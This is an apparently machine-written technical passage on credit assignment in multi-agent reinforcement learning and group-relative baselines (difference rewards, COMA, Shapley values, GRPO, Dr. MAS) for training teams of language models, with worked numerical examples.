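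Mechanism design uses the free term $h_i$ in a Groves scheme to set how much money changes hands. In multi-agent learning, the free term $D$ determines how many samples the agents need, an effect that Wolpert and Tumer said mechanism design had not considered.

### Four references for one agent

The most direct choice of $D$ is the reward the team would have earned without the agent, which gives the difference reward. In the example, the team would still earn 16 without agent 1, because agent 2 is also at A, so agent 1's difference reward is 0. Agent 2's is 0 for the same reason. Without agent 3, the team would earn 10, so agent 3's difference reward is 6.

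The counterfactual baseline averages over agent 3's own choice instead. If agent 3 is equally likely to choose either site, the baseline is $0.5\times16+0.5\times10=13$. The advantage is then +3 for going to B and −3 for going to A.

Neither reference changes the expected gradient, but they differ in how much noise they leave in the estimate. Suppose all three agents choose each site with probability 1/2. Averaged over the others' choices, the team earns 14.5 when agent 3 goes to A and 13.5 when it goes to B, so if agent 3's policy has one parameter, its gradient is 0.25. The table gives the variance of a single gradient estimate. The last column is for a team made up of ten such groups of three, where each group has its own pair of sites and all thirty agents share one reward.

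| Reference subtracted | Variance, one group | Variance, ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.19 | 4,932.44 |
| State value (14, or 140 for ten groups) | 3.19 | 32.44 |
| Team reward without agent 3 | 4.19 | 4.19 |
| Counterfactual baseline | 2.06 | 2.06 |

In the small team, the plain state value gives a less noisy gradient estimate than removing agent 3. The reward without agent 3 always equals what the worse of its two actions would have earned. When the other two agents are at the same site, that reward is 3 or 5 below the average of the two actions, and the gap adds noise. In the large team, the state value removes none of the random variation from the other nine groups, and agent 3 would need about 519 draws to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient. The two references that hold the other agents' actions fixed cancel that variation exactly, and with the counterfactual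 baseline 33 draws are enough.

### The default action and the bar problem

Wolpert and Tumer called the difference reward the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Their general form replaces the agent's action with a fixed default $c_i$, which they called the clamping parameter:

$$\mathrm{WLU}_i=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(c_i,a_{-i}).$$

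Removal is the special case in which the default is to do nothing. Any default gives a factored reward, by the proof above. If agent 3's default is to go to A, the reference is 10, and the agent's reward is 6 at B and 0 at A. If its default is to go to B, the reference is 16, and its reward is 0 at B and −6 at A. In both cases, the agent gains 6 by choosing B over A.

The aristocrat utility replaces the fixed default with an average over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by their current probabilities. In the example that is the 13 from above. Under mild approximations, Wolpert and Tumer showed that this choice minimises expected opacity among difference rewards. They also saw a difficulty. The reference depends on the agent's current probabilities, so once the agent trains on this reward, its behaviour changes, and the reward is no longer the aristocrat utility for the new behaviour.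 They avoided this by clamping the agent to its average action, treated as if the agent could split itself between the options. (If half a visit to a site collects half its value, this also gives 13 for agent 3.)

They tested the idea on a version of the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. Every week, each player chooses one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with $y$ visitors adds $y\,e^{-y/c}$ to the team reward, where $c$ is the bar's comfortable capacity. This contribution peaks when $y = c$. The players were deliberately simple learners that kept a running estimate of the reward for each night and favoured nights with higher estimates.

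A player who trains on the team reward receives the sum of the rewards for all seven nights, and other people determine nearly all of that sum. Subtracting the reward the team would have received without the player cancels every night the player did not attend. This leaves the difference the player's visit made to the chosen night's reward, which is positive on a quiet night and negative on a crowded one. The player can compute this difference from that night's attendance alone.

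Training on the team reward worked adequately with few players but got worse as their number grew. Removing the player did much better, and clamping the player to the average action did best. With the average action, the group converged quickly to the optimum when each player attended one night. A third default, attending every night, did poorly when players could attend only a few nights. It did as well as the average action when they attended six of the seven, where the two defaults are nearly the same. All three defaults were equally well aligned, and the gaps between them came from noise. However, the average action is harder to use in practice because computing its reference requires the attendance on all seven nights.

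### COMA

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues raised three objections to difference rewards. Computing them usually requires a simulator that can replay the same moment with one action changed, with a separate replay for every agent. Neither StarCraft, their test environment, nor the real world allows such replays. Earlier work had replaced the simulator with a learned reward function, but a designer still had to choose a default action, which is hard in many applications. The aristocrat utility needs no default action, but it depends on the policy it trains.

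Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, answered all three with COMA, which works as follows.

1. The agents play episodes. Each chooses its actions from its own history of observations.
2. A central critic, which sees the full state, learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$.
3. For agent $i$, the critic takes in the state and the actions that the other agents actually chose. It outputs one value for each action that agent $i$ could have taken.
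4. The learning rule averages these values over agent $i$'s policy to get the counterfactual baseline, and subtracts it from the value of the action taken:

$$A^i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{b}\pi_i(b)\,Q\big(s,(b,a_{-i})\big).$$

5. Agent $i$'s policy moves by this advantage times the score of its action.

For agent 3 in the example, a well-trained critic outputs 16 for B and 10 for A, and the remaining arithmetic is the same as before. The critic needs one pass per agent and no replay. It has as many outputs as one agent has actions, while a network with an output for every joint action would need that number raised to the power of the team size.

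As with the state value, the baseline can depend on the policy without causing problems here. Wolpert and Tumer's players, however, estimated the reward of each action and compared the estimates over time, so a reward that kept changing with their behaviour would have made those comparisons unreliable.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* lists two purposes for COMA's baseline, reducing variance and improving credit assignment. With an exact critic, the baseline improves credit assignment only by reducing variance. The expected gradient on the raw team reward already credits each agent correctly, and the baseline reduces the number of samples needed to estimate that gradient.

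In the StarCraft experiments, each unit could see only within its firing range. The units shared one reward: the damage they inflicted minus half the damage they took, plus bonuses for kills and for winning. The table shows the average win rate in percent over 35 training runs. Comparison with the middle column comes closest to isolating the effect of the baseline, because that method also learned $Q$ centrally but subtracted the state value instead.

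| Own team, fighting an equal one | Independent learners (better of two versions) | Central critic, state value as baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The counterfactual baseline improved COMA by 4 to 10 points, though the confidence intervals overlap on the smallest map. On the mixed team, the hand-written rule, which runs forward and concentrates fire on one enemy at a time, beat every learned policy. The teams were also small, and the variance bounds of Kuba and colleagues suggest that the baseline helps small teams least. Foerster and colleagues left larger teams to future work and expected central critics to be harder to train with more agents.

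COMA's weak point is the critic. Both terms of the advantage come from it, so its mistakes about the action taken bias the gradient.

### Differencing the reward instead of the return

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) proposed removing this critic. A critic that estimates returns learns partly from its own predictions for later states, which change as it learns and as the policies change. A reward function is easier to learn because the agents observe the true reward at every step, so a network can fit it by ordinary regression.

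Their method, Dr.Reinforce, takes each step of an episode separately. It computes the team reward for that step, minus the average reward over what agent $i$ might have done at that step:

$$\Delta R^i_t=R(s_t,a_t)-\sum_b\pi_i(b\mid s_t)\,R\big(s_t,(b,a_{-i,t})\big).$$

It then adds up these differences, with discounting, from the current step to the end of the episode and multiplies the sum by the score of the current action. If the reward function is unknown, the variant Dr.ReinforceR uses the observed reward for the first term and a learned reward network for the second.

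Castellini and colleagues claimed to prove that this amounts to subtracting an unbiased baseline from the ordinary return, but their proof has a gap. They take the supposed baseline for step $t$ outside the sum over the agent's actions, as though it were the same for every action. But it includes the averages for all later steps, and those depend on later states, which the action at step $t$ may have changed.

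The consequence is severe. In any later state, and for any actions of the others, the agent's own choice averages out:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta R^i_{t+l}\,\big|\,s_{t+l},a_{-i,t+l}\big]=0\qquad(l\ge1).$$

An agent's later difference rewards therefore average zero under its current policy, whatever it does now, so in expectation the method trains each agent only on the immediate reward. Suppose an agent can open a gate at the first step, for no immediate reward. At the second step, the team receives a reward of 10 if the gate is open, whatever the agent does then. The agent's difference reward is zero at both steps, so it never learns to open the gate. The claimed equivalence holds in one-step tasks, and more generally when an agent's actions do not affect later states.

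Subtracting only the current step's average from the full return would fix this, because that average includes nothing that happens after the action. COMA avoids the problem because its $Q$ includes later consequences. Wolpert and Tumer's earlier *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* also accounts for them. It clamps an agent's whole effect set, meaning everything the agent influences at any later time, and proves that the resulting rewards are factored.

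The flaw probably doesn't show in the paper's two tasks, because an agent can do well in both by moving greedily towards its target. In the multi-rover task, a long-standing test for difference rewards, agents on a 10-by-10 grid try to spread out over the same number of landmarks as agents. The team reward depends on the distance from each landmark to its nearest agent, with a penalty for collisions. In the predator-prey task, the team earns a reward whenever a predator is within one cell of the prey, which moves randomly.

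With the exact reward function, Dr.Reinforce learned good policies in both tasks at every team size tested, up to eight agents. With a learned reward network, the results depended on the task. On predator-prey, Dr.ReinforceR stayed close to the exact version. On multi-rover it matched the exact version with three agents and fell behind with more, though it still beat COMA. COMA did well with three rovers, but with five or eight predators it did worse than agents that learned independently from the team reward. (The learning rates came from a search with three agents and stayed the same for larger teams, which may have hurt some methods more than others.)

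Castellini and colleagues traced these results to prediction errors. On multi-rover, the reward network was accurate for situations from training, but its errors on randomly drawn states and actions grew with team size. COMA's critic overestimated most values on multi-rover and underestimated them on predator-prey. In a separate test, they added artificial noise to the rewards in the reference. Symmetric noise largely cancelled in the average over actions, but setting some rewards to zero did substantial harm, especially on multi-rover, where nearly every situation has its own reward.

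Errors in Dr.ReinforceR's learned reward network matter less than errors in COMA's critic, regardless of how easy each is to learn. Dr.ReinforceR uses the network only to compute the baseline, so at the current step the network's errors add noise but no bias. COMA could also avoid this bias by replacing $Q(s,a)$ with the observed return, but sampled returns would add variance.

A counterfactual comparison can also be added to the reward as a bonus. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) compare the state changes each agent causes with those its policy would usually cause, and reward the agent for the difference if its changes influence how the opponents later respond. The agent's own action affects this bonus, so the bonus is part of the objective and the proof for difference rewards does not cover it. To keep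 the bonus in line with the team's goal, the method favours changes to which the critic's estimate of team value is sensitive.

### Dividing the credit between redundant agents

Removal gave agents 1 and 2 no credit, although the team would lose 10 if both were removed. Zero credit is right for learning, because with agent 2 at A and agent 3 at B, the team earns 16 wherever agent 1 goes. If agent 2 visits A only with probability $p$, agent 1 raises the expected team reward by $10(1-p)$ by going to A rather than B, so it automatically regains an incentive to go there.

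A difference reward of zero is a misleading measure of what an agent contributed. If an operator switched off every agent that received zero, the team would lose site A. The difference rewards add up to 6, while the team earned 16.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the whole amount. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, in random order, and that each receives the increase in the team reward at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is its average increase over all orders:

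$$\phi_i=\sum_{Z\not\ni i}\frac{|Z|!\,(n-|Z|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(Z\cup\{i\})-v(Z)\big].$$

Here $Z$ runs over all groups of agents without $i$, and $v(Z)$ is what that group would earn. Agent 1 adds 10 if it joins before agent 2 and nothing if it joins after, so it receives 5. Agent 2 also receives 5, and agent 3 receives 6 because it always adds 6, so the shares sum to 16.

This fairness can lower the team reward. Suppose site B in the two-site example were worth 3 instead of 6. Agent 3 would receive 3 at B, but 3.33 if it joined the others at A, where the three would share 10 equally. An agent trained on its Shapley value would therefore move to A, and the team reward would fall from 13 to 10. An agent trained on the difference reward would stay at B, where it would receive 3 instead of 0 at A.

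Agent 3 cannot affect what a group earns without it, so the problem comes from the term that this reference is subtracted from. An agent that trains on its Shapley value maximises the average reward of the smaller teams it joins as the full team is assembled, and a small team that has not yet covered A gains more from a visit to A. Groves schemes involve a related trade-off, since they keep everyone's incentives aligned but their payments do not balance in general.

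The other difficulty is computation, because the number of groups doubles with each additional agent. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) reduces the computation in a related problem, where credit is divided among one agent's successive actions instead of among teammates. The method replaces a random subset of the actions with draws from a comparison policy, simulates how the episode would then have gone, and estimates the credit for all $T$ actions from that single subset in time proportional to $T$. The paper proves that using these credits as rewards preserves the optimal policy in that single-agent setting, but the example above rules out the same guarantee for shares divided among teammates.

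The method still needs a comparison policy as its default. Comparing with a uniformly random policy measures how much better an action was than random behaviour, comparing with a fixed earlier policy measures improvement over that policy, and comparing with the agent's current policy measures whether this particular action mattered. For training, the paper uses the current policy, as COMA does.

### Credit between two language models

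An idle agent can also get credit in a team of language models. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on mathematics problems. The Thinker writes out some reasoning, and the Solver reads it and gives the final answer, which an automatic checker marks as right or wrong. If both models train on that mark, the Thinker gets credit for a correct answer even when the Solver would have found it alone.

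Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO) has the Solver attempt each problem again without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the joint attempt's score minus the solo attempt's score. The solo score is an action-independent baseline for the Thinker because it doesn't depend on the Thinker's text. The Solver has no comparable baseline, because a team without a Solver gives no answer. Instead, the Solver trains on a weighted mix of its joint and solo results, with more weight on the joint results if the Thinker has helped in the past.

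Li and colleagues chose to leave out one role rather than compute Shapley values because leaving out a role requires only one extra attempt per joint attempt. They acknowledged that this method can misjudge contributions when the roles interact strongly.

The results are mixed. For pairs built on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Test | Shared reward | CCPO |
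|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| AIME25 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| AMC23 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Gaokao2023 | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| Minerva Math | 24.6 | 26.1 |

Across all four models, CCPO did better in 13 of 18 cases. Most of the differences are small for the size of the tests. The gain on MATH500 is 11 problems out of 500. AMC23 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which corresponds to a 40-problem test, so the large drop there is five problems. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the comparison did not control for the extra compute CCPO needs for the solo attempts. With a different optimiser, the ranking on MATH500 reversed for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which scored 87.0 with the shared reward and 84.4 with CCPO.

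The formulas also give a reason to doubt that the counterfactual helps the Thinker at all. For each problem, CCPO makes four joint and four solo attempts, pairs them up, and subtracts the average credit over the four pairs from each pair's credit. This removes whatever the solo attempts reveal about how easy the problem is for the Solver. What remains of each solo attempt is random variation unrelated to the Thinker's text in the same pair. If all four joint attempts succeed and two of the four solo attempts fail, the Thinker learns to favour the two texts that happened to be paired with a failure and to avoid the other two. With a shared reward and the same averaging, all four updates would be zero.

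If the joint attempts succeed with probability $p$ and the solo attempts with probability $q$, the variance of the Thinker's credit on a given problem rises from $p(1-p)$ to $p(1-p)+q(1-q)$ before rescaling. The expected update direction for that problem stays the same. Any gain would therefore have to come from how CCPO weights problems against each other, or from the Solver's separate reward.

One of the paper's checks fits the second explanation. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from the trained 7B pair, the Solver alone still scored 76.0 on MATH500, slightly above the full pair trained on the shared reward. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 pair, the Solver alone scored 52.0 and the full pair 51.8. But the smallest model's Solver scored 56.4 alone, below the 60.0 of the full pair trained on the shared reward.

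The same paper tests a method that takes less compute because it needs no solo attempts. After each problem, the two models rate themselves and each other, and the ratings shift credit for a success, or blame for a failure, from one model to the other. A model's own ratings can therefore raise its reward without improving the answer, so this reward is not strictly factored. To limit this effect, the method caps the shift at 0.2. The base reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a right answer always earns a higher reward than a wrong one.

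## What happens when the baseline is the average of other attempts at the same task?

When a language model attempts the same problem several times, the average reward shows how well it usually does on that problem. This average can replace a learned critic as the baseline. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this works only if the model writes several answers to each prompt, which is common practice in language-model training.

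REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed in 2019, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts. *Back to Basics* (2024) tested it on language models trained from human preferences. It beat PPO, which uses a learned critic, on every dataset and model in the comparison.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for a mathematics model, takes each attempt's reward and subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including that attempt. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

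### Four attempts at one problem

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times, and an automatic checker gives the attempts rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The other three rewards average 1/3 for a correct attempt and 2/3 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation of all four rewards are both 1/2.

| Reward | RLOO advantage | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2/3 | +1/2 | +1 |
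| 0 | −2/3 | −1/2 | −1 |

The third column is three quarters of the second, which is the factor of $(G-1)/G$ mentioned earlier. To derive it, write $b_i$ for the average reward of the $G-1$ attempts other than $i$. The group mean is then $\mu=\frac{1}{G}\big(R_i+(G-1)b_i\big)$, and

$$R_i-\mu=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)(R_i-b_i).$$

An attempt's own reward makes up $1/G$ of the group mean, so subtracting the mean cancels $1/G$ of the signal.

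Both baselines are noisy estimates of the true state value because they average only a few attempts. With four attempts, the variance of the RLOO advantage is one third larger than it would be with the exact value. With eight attempts, it is one seventh larger.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division is a different matter, because each problem has its own standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out its effect for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, the GRPO update for that problem is

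$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average scores of the correct and the wrong attempts. Without the division, $\sigma^2$ takes the place of $\sigma$.

Let $p$ be the model's success rate on the problem. In any group with both right and wrong attempts, the expected value of $\bar s_+-\bar s_-$ is $\nabla p/\big(p(1-p)\big)$ for every $k$. On a single problem with right-or-wrong rewards, the division therefore changes the length of the expected update but not its direction. It also changes how much each problem counts relative to the others. The table shows the weight given to an increase in the success rate.

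| Success rate | Mean subtracted only, 8 attempts | Also divided, 8 attempts | Also divided, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.875 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.875 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.875 | 2.47 | 4.59 |

Suppose a change to the model would raise success by 1.2 percentage points on a problem it solves 50% of the time and lower it by 1 point on a problem it solves 5% of the time. Average success over the two problems would rise. But with eight attempts per problem and division by the standard deviation of their rewards, the gain counts for $1.2\times1.86=2.23$ and the loss for $1\times2.47=2.47$, so training pushes against the change.

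In very large groups the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the slope of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average success rate. Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without dividing by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with eight attempts per problem, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

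When rewards take more than two values, the division can also change what the model learns on a single problem. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with two attempts, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. In the earlier choice between a sure 4 and a coin flip for 10 or 0, the coin flip is better on average but beats the sure reward only half the time, so the expected update is zero. If the gamble instead paid 11 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise, it would still be better on average (4.95), but training would favour the sure 4.

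GRPO in its original form also divides each attempt's contribution by the length of its answer. That length depends on the model's actions, so the baseline no longer cancels. The rule favours long wrong answers over short ones, because it penalises them less per token (a word or part of a word). If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5, the penalty per token is 0.005 for a 100-token answer and 0.0005 for a 1,000-token answer.

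A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") drops both divisions. How much this helps depends on the data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and found that omitting the standard deviation made training more stable and effective when rewards were highly concentrated, as on easy problems. They recommended subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which is the same for every problem and so doesn't change their relative weights. In a much smaller test, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method. Its average gain was smaller than the difference between its two runs.

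### When all the rewards are equal

If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the rewards give no evidence about which answers were better. Each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so GRPO's formula gives zero divided by zero, and the group contributes no update.

With $G$ attempts and success rate $p$, the probability that all rewards are equal is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. This is 12.5% for four attempts at a problem the model solves half the time, and 66% for eight attempts at one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of Big-Math problems would give no signal with eight attempts, and 17% with 64. More attempts would not help with the roughly 11% of problems whose recorded success rates were exactly 0 or 1, as long as those rates hold.

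DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward and samples others until the batch is full. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that the mean reward in the remaining groups is a biased estimate of the success rate. On average, it is too high for problems with success rates below one half and too low for those with success rates above one half. For a problem with a 10% success rate and four attempts per group, the mean reward in the remaining groups averages 29%.

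This bias affects the update less than it might seem, because the discarded groups would have added nothing. Removing them doesn't change the sum of the updates. If the system replaces them with problems drawn from the same pool, every problem's expected contribution grows by the same factor. If it instead retries the same problem until it gets a mixed group, the weight of the 10% problem is multiplied by 2.9.

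Another remedy is to give partial credit. A program usually has to pass many tests, and in *Beyond Binary* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded programs that passed only some of them. Simply rewarding the fraction of tests passed left far fewer groups without a signal, but it could produce a worse model than rewarding only programs that passed every test. In 53% of the problems in one dataset, more than 90% of the tests were easy for the model, meaning that over 80% of its attempts passed each one.

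The many easy tests dominate learning because they make up most of the reward, not because they inflate the baseline, as Wang and colleagues argued. A baseline that does not depend on the action cannot change the expected direction of learning, however high it is. Their remedy still addresses the problem because it gives less weight to easy tests and to tests of similar difficulty, and adds a reward for passing the whole suite. It raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by up to 8.83 points over the alternatives.

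### Why separate attempts are not rivals

Group baselines look like a contest because the advantages within a group sum to zero, and an attempt's advantage over the group mean is larger when the others fail. If one of the two wrong attempts above had succeeded, the rewards would have been 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantage of each attempt that was already correct would have fallen from 1/2 to 1/4.

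However, the attempts run in separate copies of the task, so nothing the model does in one copy can affect another. The other rewards have the same distribution whichever answer this attempt gives, and the term $\nabla\mathbb{E}[C]$ in the identity for training on $R_i-C$ is therefore zero. The comparison creates no incentive to harm the other attempts, because no action the model could learn would harm them.

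In the earlier example of two robots on one conveyor belt, robot A learned to block the belt because blocking lowered B's reward, which the training rule subtracted from A's. Suppose instead that A trains in four separate copies of the factory, and the rule subtracts the average of A's own rewards in the other three. Blocking the belt in one copy lowers A's reward there from 3 to 2 but doesn't change the average being subtracted, so A learns to gather.

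All the attempts come from one policy, so changing its parameters affects every reward in the next group. The learning rule ignores this effect for the same reason it treats the state value as fixed during a step.

Whether the attempts are separate depends on the training system, not the formula. If several attempts wrote to the same database or competed for the same limited search tool, one could affect another's reward. They would then be peers in a shared environment, even though they were still labeled a group in the code.

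### When the reward itself links the attempts

Separate copies do not make the attempts independent if the reward for one answer depends on the other answers. Designers use such rewards to keep a model's answers varied, for example by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. Each answer then affects the rewards of the others, even though the model produces each one without seeing the rest.

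Gao and colleagues worked out what the group baseline does in this case. In a group of $K$ answers, the RLOO baseline for one answer is the average reward of the other $K-1$. The expected update therefore follows the gradient of

$$\text{own reward}-\frac{1}{K-1}\times\text{total reward of the other answers},$$

where the gradient counts only the effects of the answer under judgment. Subtracting the group mean gives the same direction. To raise the total reward of the group, the second term would need a weight of +1. With a negative weight, training favours answers that lower the rewards of the others, and Gao and colleagues describe the result as a zero-sum tournament.

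With two answers, a bonus for being different has no effect. Suppose two answers of equal quality earn 2.4 each if they differ and 0.8 each if they are the same. Both get an advantage of zero either way, because their rewards are equal. Larger groups preserve less than half of the bonus's proper weight, with one third preserved for four answers and three sevenths for eight.

The remedy is a difference reward, which gives each answer the group's total reward minus $K/(K-1)$ times the total that the remaining answers would have earned as a separate group. The subtracted term does not depend on the answer being scored, so the expected update follows the gradient of the group's total reward. With only two answers, the remaining one has no other answer to differ from, so the method instead subtracts an estimate based on that answer and the rest of the batch.

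In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model had to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The reward was highest when its answers matched the country's distribution of opinion. Before training, the squared error on new questions was 0.20. With two answers per question, GRPO raised the error to 0.49 because the model nearly always gave the same answer. The corrected method lowered it to 0.08. With eight answers per question, GRPO lowered it only to 0.18.

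In a second experiment, the reward combined quality and variety in open-ended writing. GRPO with two answers reduced the average number of distinct answers out of ten from 4.33 to 2.65, while the corrected method raised it to 4.56. When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the GRPO model gave 23 in seven of ten attempts.

Wang and colleagues' method computes its test weights from the group's pass rates, so an attempt that passes a test can change the reward the other attempts receive for passing it.

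### One baseline for a team with different roles

Teams of language models raise a problem that a single model does not. In a search team, for example, a verifier decides whether the team has enough information, then calls an answer agent if it does or a search agent if it doesn't. The team receives one reward for the final answer. Applied directly, GRPO runs the whole team several times on the same question, standardises the team rewards within that group, and gives every output in an attempt the same advantage.

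The agents don't all work equally often in every attempt. A search agent may do most of its work in attempts that are going badly, so the average reward over its outputs is lower than the average over all attempts. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, studied what this does to the size of the updates. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the team reward over all attempts, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ the same statistics over agent $k$'s outputs. The mean squared size of agent $k$'s gradient is then the mean squared size of its score times

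$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

plus a correction for any correlation between the size of the score and the squared advantage. The factor is simply the average of $(R-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$ over the agent's outputs.

Suppose the team attempts a question five times and succeeds four times, so $\mu=0.8$ and $\sigma=0.4$. The search agent writes three queries in the failed attempt and one in a successful attempt. Over its four outputs, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives $\mu_k=0.25$ and $\sigma_k^2=0.1875$. The factor is

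$$\frac{0.1875+(0.25-0.8)^2}{0.16}=3.06.$$

Each of the three queries in the failed attempt gets an advantage of −2, and the query in the successful attempt gets +0.5. The average is −1.375, so training mostly lowers the probability of the queries the search agent wrote. As with any baseline that doesn't depend on the action, this shift adds noise to the update without changing its expected direction.

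Dr. MAS (MAS stands for "multi-agent system") standardises each agent's advantages with that agent's own mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. In the example, the three queries now get −0.58 each and the fourth gets +1.73. Their average is zero and their mean square is 1, which replaces the factor of 3.06.

The agent's own mean is not perfectly action-independent. Suppose agent $k$ produces $n_i$ outputs in attempt $i$ and $N$ outputs in all the other attempts, and let $b$ be the average reward over those $N$ outputs. Then

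$$R_i-\mu_k=\frac{N}{n_i+N}\,(R_i-b).$$

With one model and one answer per attempt, the fraction was always $(G-1)/G$, but here it depends on how often the agent acts in this attempt. If a vague query leads the verifier to request another search, $n_i$ rises and the update for each query shrinks. The method therefore introduces some bias while reducing noise.

### Experiments with Dr. MAS

Feng and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and search teams. In the mathematics team, a solver proposed a solution and a verifier accepted it or asked for a revision, for at most two rounds. This team used Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters and trained on eight attempts per problem. The search team had the three roles described above, used Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and trained on five attempts per question. The roles shared one set of parameters in some runs and had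 separate parameters in others.

The table gives avg@16, the percentage of correct answers averaged over 16 attempts per question, on six mathematics tests or seven question-answering tests. The single-agent column shows results for one model trained alone with GRPO.

| Task and model | Parameters | Single agent | Team, GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | Shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
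| Mathematics, 4B | Separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8B | Shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, 8B | Separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3B | Shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, 3B | Separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7B | Shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, 7B | Separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS beat GRPO in all eight settings. The paper reports overall gains of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search, which match the relative increases in the averages. In percentage points, the gains are 3.2 and 5.3. Three quarters of the search gain comes from the last row, where the GRPO team stopped calling the search agent. The average gain in the other three search settings is 1.8 points.

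In an ablation for that last setting, using each agent's own mean alone raised the score from 28.0 to 39.1, using its own standard deviation alone raised it to 42.9, and using both raised it to 43.8. Either change avoided most of the damage, so this test is better evidence that the changes prevent a collapse than that they improve a healthy run. In another test with the 3-billion-parameter search team and separate parameters, Feng and colleagues added per-agent standardisation to GSPO, another group-based method, and the average rose from 34.0 to 37.1.

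The formula explains only part of the instability. In the collapsed run, the search agent's gradient norm rose above 80 before the computation failed. Feng and colleagues proved that the gradient grows without limit if the factor does, but in a group of $G$ attempts the factor can't exceed $G-1$, because no standardised reward can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size. With five attempts the limit is 4, which at most doubles the typical size of the gradient. Something else must have amplified the problem. The search runs updated the model five times on each batch, so the later updates used data from an outdated policy, which may have been the cause.

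### Separate baselines for roles in self-play

The same mismatch arises in two-player self-play, where a language model plays both sides of a game. Feng and colleagues mention two systems that train models this way, SPIRAL and MARSHAL. SPIRAL subtracts a separate running average for each game and role, and MARSHAL normalises each player's advantages separately.

Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and the player who moves first wins 80% of games against a copy of itself. The first player's average reward is +0.6 and the second player's is −0.6. The average over both roles is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and most of the second player's moves get a negative advantage however well it plays. With a separate baseline for each role, a win gives the first player an advantage of +0.4 and the second player an advantage of +1.6. The average squared advantage falls from 1 to 0.64.

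The players' roles are settled before the first move, so a baseline may depend on them.

### What a shared advantage leaves unassigned

MAGRPO, a multi-agent version of GRPO, has the whole team attempt a task several times and compares each joint reward with the average across those attempts. Gao and colleagues note that methods of this kind keep their original objective, because the baseline comes from independent episodes. An agent can affect its teammates' work within its own episode, but not the team's reward in the other episodes.

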